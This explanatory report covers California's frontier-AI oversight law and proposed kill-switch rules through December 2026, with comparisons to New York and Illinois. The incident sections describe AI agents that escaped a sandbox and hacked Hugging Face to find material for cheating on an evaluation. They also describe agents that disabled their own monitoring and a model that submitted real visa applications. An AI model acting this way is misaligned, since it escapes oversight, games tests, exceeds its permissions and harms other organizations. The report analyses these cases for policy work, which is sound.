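# Independent oversight of AI companies and emergency shutdown ("kill switch") requirements in state AI law

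## What the rules are and how they came about

California has written, or proposes to write, requirements for independent oversight and emergency shutdown into its law for companies that build the most powerful AI models. Independent oversight means that people outside a company check its claims about the safety of its models. Emergency shutdown means that the company must be able to stop a model it controls, an ability newspapers usually call a "kill switch". As of 6 December 2026, large developers had to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Two newer statutes had set up a system for recognizing outside checkers, which no company yet had to use. The shutdown duty existed only in recommendations and draft bills.

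The rules concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more computing power than a legal threshold. California's current law sets that threshold at 10^26 operations. To train a frontier model, a developer runs many thousands of specialized chips in data centers for weeks or months. The chips process enormous amounts of text and other data in small batches. After each batch, a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the next output comes a little closer to the target. The result is a set of files containing those weights. To run the model, the developer loads copies of the files onto chips in its own data centers or a cloud company's, and the copies answer requests sent over the internet.

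A person using a chatbot sends one request at a time, whereas an agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly. It carries out the steps the model generates, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the results to the model, often with nobody watching. A single model can exist at once as a training run, a set of files and thousands of running copies, some of which may be acting on other people's computers. Stopping the model means dealing with each of these, and anyone else who has the files and enough chips can start it again.

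### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat whose San Francisco district is home to the best-known AI companies, proposed both outside audits and a shutdown requirement in a 2024 bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety and security protocol before training began, assess the model's risks and build in a way to shut it down, according to a later summary by staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. From January 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and, according to the bill digest on LegiPlex, show the state attorney general the unredacted audit on request. The shutdown requirement covered only models that a company directly controlled, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The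 bill also addressed legal liability for harm.

Michigan Public (2024) reported that legislators passed the bill by a wide margin over the objections of much of the industry. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* listed OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, among the public opponents. Elon Musk supported the bill, and two former OpenAI employees wrote to the governor to criticize the company for opposing it.

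Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it held large systems to strict standards even for the most basic functions. He wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", as quoted in The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*. He also worried about innovation, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

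The first objection implies that the bill was too narrow and the second that it was too broad, but both rest on the view that danger depends more on how people use a system than on how much computing went into it. Critics doubted that this was Newsom's real reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, pointed out that Newsom was in effect rejecting a safety bill for not regulating enough, and found that hard to believe. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*.

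### The 2025 report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, the Governor of California (2024) announced that three academics would help the state develop a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group finished in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, but offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". They wrote that companies should publish more about their models and that the state should be able to check what they publish. They discussed several ways to do this, including third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events.

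Two of the report's principles are relevant to Newsom's veto. Bommasani and colleagues held that evidence for policy includes modeling, simulation and historical comparison as well as harms that have already happened, a looser test than Newsom's phrase about empirical evidence might suggest. They also defended thresholds, including those based on computing power, as imperfect but necessary. The report did not mention a kill switch, an omission TechRepublic noted at the time.

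Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the report closely. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this roughly as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services. According to the signing announcement from the Governor of California (2025), the law also protects whistleblowers, lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, and requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year.

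SB 53 does not require independent audits. An earlier version would have required them from 2030, but the bill's backers removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported while the bill was pending. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, called the result a pared-down SB 1047.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take a more favorable view of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of the law's first year. They describe a dilemma in which legislatures may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, since companies must disclose what they do and government bodies can then check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues still want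 a stronger system of evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit over the attack in mid-November. The suit involves hundreds of agents, as KALW reported in *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public. Those claims are for a court to decide, but the break-in itself is undisputed in the press coverage.

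*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) described several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organizations' systems. By November, the governor's office was referring to dozens of such incidents.

These episodes exposed a gap in SB 53. CalMatters described the bar for mandatory reports as high, since an incident had to involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that had come about. The law may therefore not require a report when agents break into another company but injure nobody, even though the break-in shows that their developer could not contain them.

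In early September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and former colleagues publicly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea. President Trump dismissed such calls as a "conspiracy".

That same month Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, became law on 9 September, according to the chaptered text on GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026). It sets up a way for the state to recognize independent verification organizations, or verifiers, which assess AI models and systems for safety risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether AI systems comply with state law. Neither law requires companies to use a verifier or an auditor.

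### Executive Order N-9-26

On 18 September, nine days after SB 813 became law, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*. Part of the order sets deadlines for the Government Operations Agency, which runs much of the state's administration. The agency must post the application requirements and criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027. By 1 December 2027, it must complete the preparatory work that AB 1405 assigns to it and begin the duties that follow.

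The rest of the order put questions to experts. Newsom told the agency to consult the Office of Emergency Services and national specialists, and to report by 16 November on the feasibility and likely effect of changing state law in at least four ways:

- requiring all large frontier developers to have verifiers on site, carrying out periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already have to file;
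- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verifier checking on a continuing basis that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set.

Every instruction in this order goes to a state agency, and the instruction on the kill switch was to study the idea and make recommendations. People often describe the order as requiring AI companies to install a kill switch, which it does not do. CBS News reported this correctly the day the order was issued, in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The governor's own publicity made the mistake easy, however. In *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), the Governor of California promised to advance "the creation of an AI kill switch".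 The same release said that outside parties might write the companies' safety plans, whereas the signed text is about verifying plans that the companies write themselves.

### Why the governor came back to it

Newsom's explanation is that circumstances had changed. In the preamble to the order, he cited apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and agents that had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies, sometimes for months before anyone noticed. He also cited the industry leaders who were now asking for stricter regulation, and blamed Congress and the president for doing nothing. By this account, he hardly changed his mind. He had said in 2024 that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and the working group, SB 53 and the new order each built on the last.

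Others saw the order as a reversal. CalMatters called it a "change of tune" and noted that Newsom is likely to run for president in 2028 and that public alarm about AI is growing. Wiener welcomed the order and said the framework he laid out in 2024 was still guiding policy in 2026.

The veto message helps in judging between them. Newsom complained in 2024 that SB 1047 looked only at the biggest models. But SB 53, which he signed, also uses size thresholds, and all four of his 2026 questions concern frontier models or the companies that build them. None of the questions covers the small, specialized systems he had warned about. His complaint about context has also held up poorly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a test environment, and a rule keyed to sensitive uses such as medicine or lending would probably have missed them.

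Newsom had also demanded evidence. In 2024 the case for a shutdown duty rested largely on forecasts, but by September 2026 AI agents had escaped their developers' control. More of the industry had also come to accept outside evaluation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI said they would commit to it. The incidents explain reasonably well why Newsom acted when he did, but not why he seems to have dropped his objections to the design of SB 1047 without answering them.

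### The November report and the draft bills

Newsom named four advisers on 23 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, was the first White House chief digital officer. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University works on legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study was once acting head of the White House science office, and Rob Reich of Stanford had advised the United States AI Safety Institute.

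The 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is formally the work of the Government Operations Agency, though news stories tend to credit the panel. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) explains that the agency consulted the four advisers and the Office of Emergency Services. The report is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* reports that he offered it as a template for federal law, in a week when a series of technology outages had people asking whether AI was to blame.

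The agency answered yes to most of the governor's questions. It recommended that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would need a verified "risk containment protocol", a plan and system for intervening at several levels instead of through one switch. The state could issue a shutdown order, a binding instruction to stop a model, in an emergency that the developer cannot or will not contain. Incident reports would cover more and be due sooner. The agency also proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, although the governor's order had not listed this.

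The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk. Jefferson Public Radio noted in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that they leave out discrimination by automated systems, job losses and harm to children's mental health. But the report's coauthors argue that accredited auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later.

Most of the early reactions in circulation come from *What they are saying* (2026), a collection compiled by the California governor's office, so it is no surprise that they are favorable. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI had expected the kill-switch section to be rather silly but found it helpful. Bullock also observed that the agency had left the legislature to decide who selects the verifiers and who pays them. Anthropic's response, from its chief global affairs officer, Cuéllar, was encouraging but did not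 endorse the whole plan. Cuéllar also co-led the state's 2025 report.

Recommendations are not binding, and Newsom leaves office in January. On 23 November he said that his administration had drafted legislation that he wanted passed within 30 days, Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. He expected the next administration to achieve the same result, but five or six months later. On 1 December he said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report. CalMatters, in *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), pointed to two senators with proposals in the area: McNerney, on safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Josh Becker, on the pace of AI development. Newsom also promised another executive order for the following week so that agencies could start preparing for the proposed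 laws.

As of 6 December the legislature had passed none of this. Its new members were to be sworn in the next day, and CalMatters thought the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, was more likely to be the one to call any special session.

Becerra has committed to much of the plan. In a written statement he called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and said he would move quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who is campaigning for the plan, points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Becerra did not mention the cap on recursive self-improvement. The omission may mean nothing, but the cap is the part of the package that Becerra, who would have to sign it, has not publicly committed to.

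Wiblin explains that a law California passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028 by default. An urgency bill takes effect on signature but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more seats than that, but the bill may have to be weaker to keep nearly all of their votes. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority. CalMatters reported that such a law would take effect immediately, while Wiblin says it would take effect about three months after the session ends. Both can be right if lawmakers pass an urgency bill within a special session. Without a two-thirds vote, the state would have no shutdown power until well into 2027, even if the legislature acted quickly.

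### Legal status on 6 December 2026

| Element | Source | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Deadlines for state agencies to set up the verifier and auditor systems | Executive Order N-9-26 | In force, for agencies only |
| State recognition of verifiers | SB 813 | Enacted but not yet operating; criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
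| Registry and standards for AI auditors | AB 1405 | Enacted but not yet operating; preparatory work due by 1 December 2027 |
| Duty on developers to submit to independent verification | November 2026 report | Proposed |
| State minimum standards for safety and security | November 2026 report | Proposed |
| Wider and faster incident reporting | November 2026 report | Proposed |
| Verified shutdown capability for developers | November 2026 report | Proposed |
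| State power to issue a shutdown order | November 2026 report | Proposed |
| State power to cap recursive self-improvement | November 2026 report | Proposed |

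## Which companies are covered and what they must report

SB 53 is the only one of these measures that already binds AI companies, and most of the newer proposals would amend it or use its definitions. The duties it imposes depend on how much computing power went into a model and on its developer's revenue.

### The computing and revenue tests

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks, so a program that only forecasts the weather would fall outside the law no matter how much computing it took.

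Engineers usually estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (another word for weights) and by the number of training tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as a token passes through the model, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four operations more. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

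6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about an eighth of the threshold. If the developer trains on ten times as many tokens, the total rises to 1.2 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold, although it has the same number of weights and costs no more to run.

The count also includes operations used for later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at a task), and any other material modification of the model. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Without this rule, a company could stay below the threshold by stopping the original run early and calling the rest of the training something else.

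The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who has used or intends to use 10^26 operations of computing power on it. Because the definition includes intended use, a company can be covered from the day it starts a large training run. A company that adapts another company's model is a harder case. On the natural reading, a startup that makes small changes to another company's frontier model is not a frontier developer, because it did not use the 10^26 operations itself.

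A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a conglomerate cannot avoid the classification by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. Legislators had raised the threshold from $100 million, one of several changes that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee attributed to opponents' concerns.

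Most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that meet both the computing and revenue tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Around the time Newsom signed the law, outside analysts thought only a few models had crossed the computing threshold. A frontier developer with less revenue still has to publish a short report on each model it releases, report critical safety incidents, and avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

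### Why computing power is a poor guide to danger

The threshold counts computing power because more of it has generally produced more capable models, but the relationship is inexact. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. The count also stops when training ends. A company can let a finished model work longer on each problem, or set a thousand copies to work on one, and none of that computing counts toward the threshold. The damage a model can do also depends on what people connect it to, since a model that can run commands on a network can do harm that it couldn't do in a chat window.

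In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next, and that the worm adapted its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this more concerning than the Hugging Face break-in. Yet by the estimate above, a model with 10 billion parameters, small enough for a single machine, would need more than 1.6 quadrillion training tokens to cross California's threshold, about 17 times the larger amount in the worked example.

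In its SB 53 findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. For now, the law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models.

Developers can calculate computing power in advance, which is an advantage of using it as a threshold. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A company can't use a test of a model's capabilities to tell before training whether it will be covered, because the test can't be run until the model exists. It seems fairest to treat the computing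 threshold as an easy way to choose which models deserve a closer look, rather than as a measurement of danger.

The Government Operations Agency's November report proposes adding a test based on research spending and covering dangerous models below the computing threshold. The spending test would cover companies that SB 53's revenue threshold misses. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing has no revenue, so it cannot be a large frontier developer under SB 53, whatever it is training.

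A rule that covers dangerous models below the threshold will be harder to draft. Someone has to decide that a model is dangerous, and by then its developer may have trained and released it without expecting to be covered. A published list of abilities that trigger coverage, such as breaking into defended networks without human help, would probably give companies more warning than a general state power to select models.

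Accounts of the plan also differ on who would have to meet the proposed minimum standards. The Governor of California described baseline standards "for all AI developers", while Wiblin says they would bind every large frontier AI company. Taken literally, the governor's phrase would cover any small business that trains its own model. Wiblin's narrower version fits better with the September order, whose questions were only about frontier models and their developers.

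### What covered companies already owe

The main duty of a large frontier developer is to publish its safety framework, which SB 53 calls a frontier AI framework. The law lists ten subjects for it. They include:

- how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, and what it does then;
- how it reviews those decisions before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
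- how it protects unreleased weights from theft;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- how it handles the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

The framework must also cover the use of third parties to assess risks, but a company only has to describe its approach. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

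SB 53 sets no minimum for how strict a company's framework must be, but it requires the company to comply with the framework it writes. Because voluntary promises become legal obligations once they are in the document, companies have a reason to promise little or to write vaguely. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California makes early and will live with for years.

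A frontier developer must issue a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model it deploys. Every report must give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation, so a model that a company keeps for its own use needs no transparency report.

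This is a sizable exception, because some recent trouble has come from models the public could not use. OpenAI was testing two models when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and one of those models was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Cal OES accepts them confidentially through an online portal, described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The public can use the same portal to report incidents.

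Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time.

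The law also protects employees who report catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, but only if they are "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way. The November report would extend protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. Former employees often speak out, as the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September did.

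| What SB 53 requires | From whom | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public, on the company's website |
| Transparency report for each deployed model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public, on the company's website |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
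| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency |

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition of a critical safety incident has four clauses, and the Hugging Face break-in is a good test of them. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's account, in which the agents were working with reduced guardrails in a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. They found a way onto the internet without human direction, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the evaluation.

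One clause covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody does not qualify. Even if a company's most powerful model were stolen, the company would have to report the theft under this clause only after it had led to a death or injury.

Another clause covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, three kinds of conduct by a model count toward catastrophic risk: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of its developer or user. The agents' conduct closely matches the second and third. But the harm must also exceed the 50-casualty or $1 billion threshold, and no published account of the break-in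 describes harm on that scale.

OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents. A separate clause covers loss of control, but it too applies only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury.

The clause on deception has no such condition. It covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI arguably had a reportable incident under this clause. Its agents got around its controls, and cheating on an evaluation misleads whoever set it. The agents were being evaluated at the time, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the evaluation was meant to test whether they would deceive OpenAI. However, escaping through a software flaw is not obviously deception,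 and the stolen credentials were used to deceive Hugging Face's systems, not OpenAI's.

State officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The officials were clearly right about the clauses that depend on injury or enormous damage. Their reading on deception is defensible, though a cautious company could have filed a report anyway. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI.

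A later discovery at OpenAI comes closer to fitting the deception clause. In October the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agents were not being tested for deception at the time. Whether the law required a report depends on whether the agents' methods were deceptive and demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so the public has no right to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

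One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the episode itself, although SB 53 probably did not require it to, because the model injured nobody and does not seem to have been deceiving Anthropic.

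### What the November report would change

The November report would remove the injury condition for loss of control, so developers would have to report any such incident even if no one was hurt. Theft of weights would also become reportable in its own right. The Los Angeles Times cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the wider rules would cover. The visa applications would probably count too, because the model was acting outside the limits Anthropic had set.

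OpenAI wants a narrower change to SB 53. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That description fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it would leave out the visa applications, which exposed no confidential information, and agents that disable their own developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems. However, OpenAI's version addresses whether companies look for incidents in the first place, which the agency's reporting rules may not.

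A reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Some of the hacks that Newsom cited in September had gone on for months. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to two makes little difference in such cases, and a company that monitors its agents poorly will find fewer incidents to report.

GovAI would go further than either proposal in some respects, recommending that developers also report near misses, preserve specified data, and accept independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. It also suggests testing safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection when they report early and candidly. Without that protection, a company that reports a loss of control within two days gives the state a written account of its own failure before it knows the cause. Bonta's suit against OpenAI has probably made companies more worried about doing so.

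A wide definition would produce many reports. Bonta has spoken of 80 known incidents, and "outside the limits its developer set" could describe anything from a break-in to an agent opening a web page it had been told to avoid. The Office of Emergency Services would need enough technical staff to quickly tell serious incidents from minor ones. The legislature could reduce this work by requiring full reports only when an agent reaches an outside system, disables a safeguard or copies weights, and letting companies list the rest periodically.

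### Deadlines for the same incident

Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, that it has lost control of a model and somebody has been injured. Under SB 53 as it stands, the developer has 15 days, until 16 March, to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

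The November proposal would set the ordinary deadline at 48 hours, or 9 a.m. on Wednesday, and keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. If the model had not injured anyone, SB 53 would probably require no report, while the proposal would still require one by Wednesday.

The 24-hour rule applies when a developer discovers that a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk, but a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only once it has caused death or bodily injury. Read literally, the law does not require an urgent warning about an escaped model that is about to hurt somebody for the first time, unless the deception clause applies. Dropping the injury condition would fix this flaw and may be the most useful change in the reporting proposals.

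A report made within two days will contain less than one made after two weeks. SB 53 already lets a developer amend its report as it learns more, so an early deadline need not leave the state relying on a poor first report. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, it must also produce an annual summary for the legislature and the governor that does not name the companies.

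Federal reporting could eventually replace some of the reporting SB 53 requires. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, which a developer may then follow instead, even if it doesn't require any report to California. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defense official in charge of designing the process. If that process becomes a standard the office can designate, California could have to rely on the federal government to pass the information on.

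### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York. The amendment replaced a computing-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

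Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It is the first law to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The requirements to undergo audits and publish frameworks take effect a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

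New York's reporting deadlines come from Greek News USA's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*, and Illinois's come from a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same two thresholds | Frontier developers, on California's model; heaviest duties on large ones |
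| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours after learning of it |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Ordinary reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
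| Shutdown capability | Not required | Not required | Not required |

From January, California will have the longest ordinary deadline of the three. In the example above, the developer would owe reports to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 March, if both laws covered the incident and the developer recognized it at once. The California report would be due 12 days later. New York's wording gives a company slightly more leeway than Illinois's, because the company may need time to *determine* that an event meets the legal definition.

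Lawyers disagree about how much the differences matter. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since developers will operate their most advanced models in all three states. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. For incident reports, the first view seems more accurate, because a company can prepare one report by the shortest deadline and send it to each state.

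New York's definition of a critical safety incident includes the same condition of materially increased catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois act as largely modeled on the other two. A second attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore go unreported in all three states, regardless of their reporting deadlines.

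## How outside verifiers are licensed, chosen and paid

Under SB 53, each developer writes its own safety framework, assesses its own models and decides whether an incident meets the legal definition. SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with outsiders who might check this work, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

### Verifiers under SB 813

An organization that wants to become a verifier applies to the Government Operations Agency. According to the signed text on GovBuddy, it must show its qualifications, describe the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and provide any documents the agency needs to check its claims. Companies, universities and nonprofits may all apply.

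The agency writes the criteria, but it must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. The law sets no figures, such as a maximum share of income that a verifier may earn from one client, which could be the most important number in the scheme.

A verifier may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but it may not agree to terms that make the payment depend on the result. This rule prohibits a bonus for a favorable report, but does not prevent the company from hiring a different verifier the next year.

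The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a verifier's status, taking into account misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and other factors. But an organization that loses its status gives up only a title, because SB 813 does not prohibit anyone from testing models without it.

Under SB 813, each verifier must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on any changes in governance or funding that bear on its independence. The report does not have to include what the verifier found at any company, so under SB 813 alone the state might not learn any of the results.

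### Auditors under AB 1405

AB 1405 applies to anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit". The signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its published safety framework would probably count, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow it, but testing whether a model can hack into a bank might not.

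The two laws are hard to reconcile on this point. SB 813 defines a verifier as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but it also lets a verifier register without auditing legal compliance. The agency will have to decide whether an organization that only tests for dangerous abilities qualifies for the registry.

To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The agency publishes these and issues a number. Nothing in the statute tells the agency to test an auditor's competence first, so registration is mostly paperwork, and the law relies on rules that apply afterward:

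- An auditor may not audit a company if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An ordinary audit fee does not count as such an interest.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including any system it materially helped to design or operate.
- It may not assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
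- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

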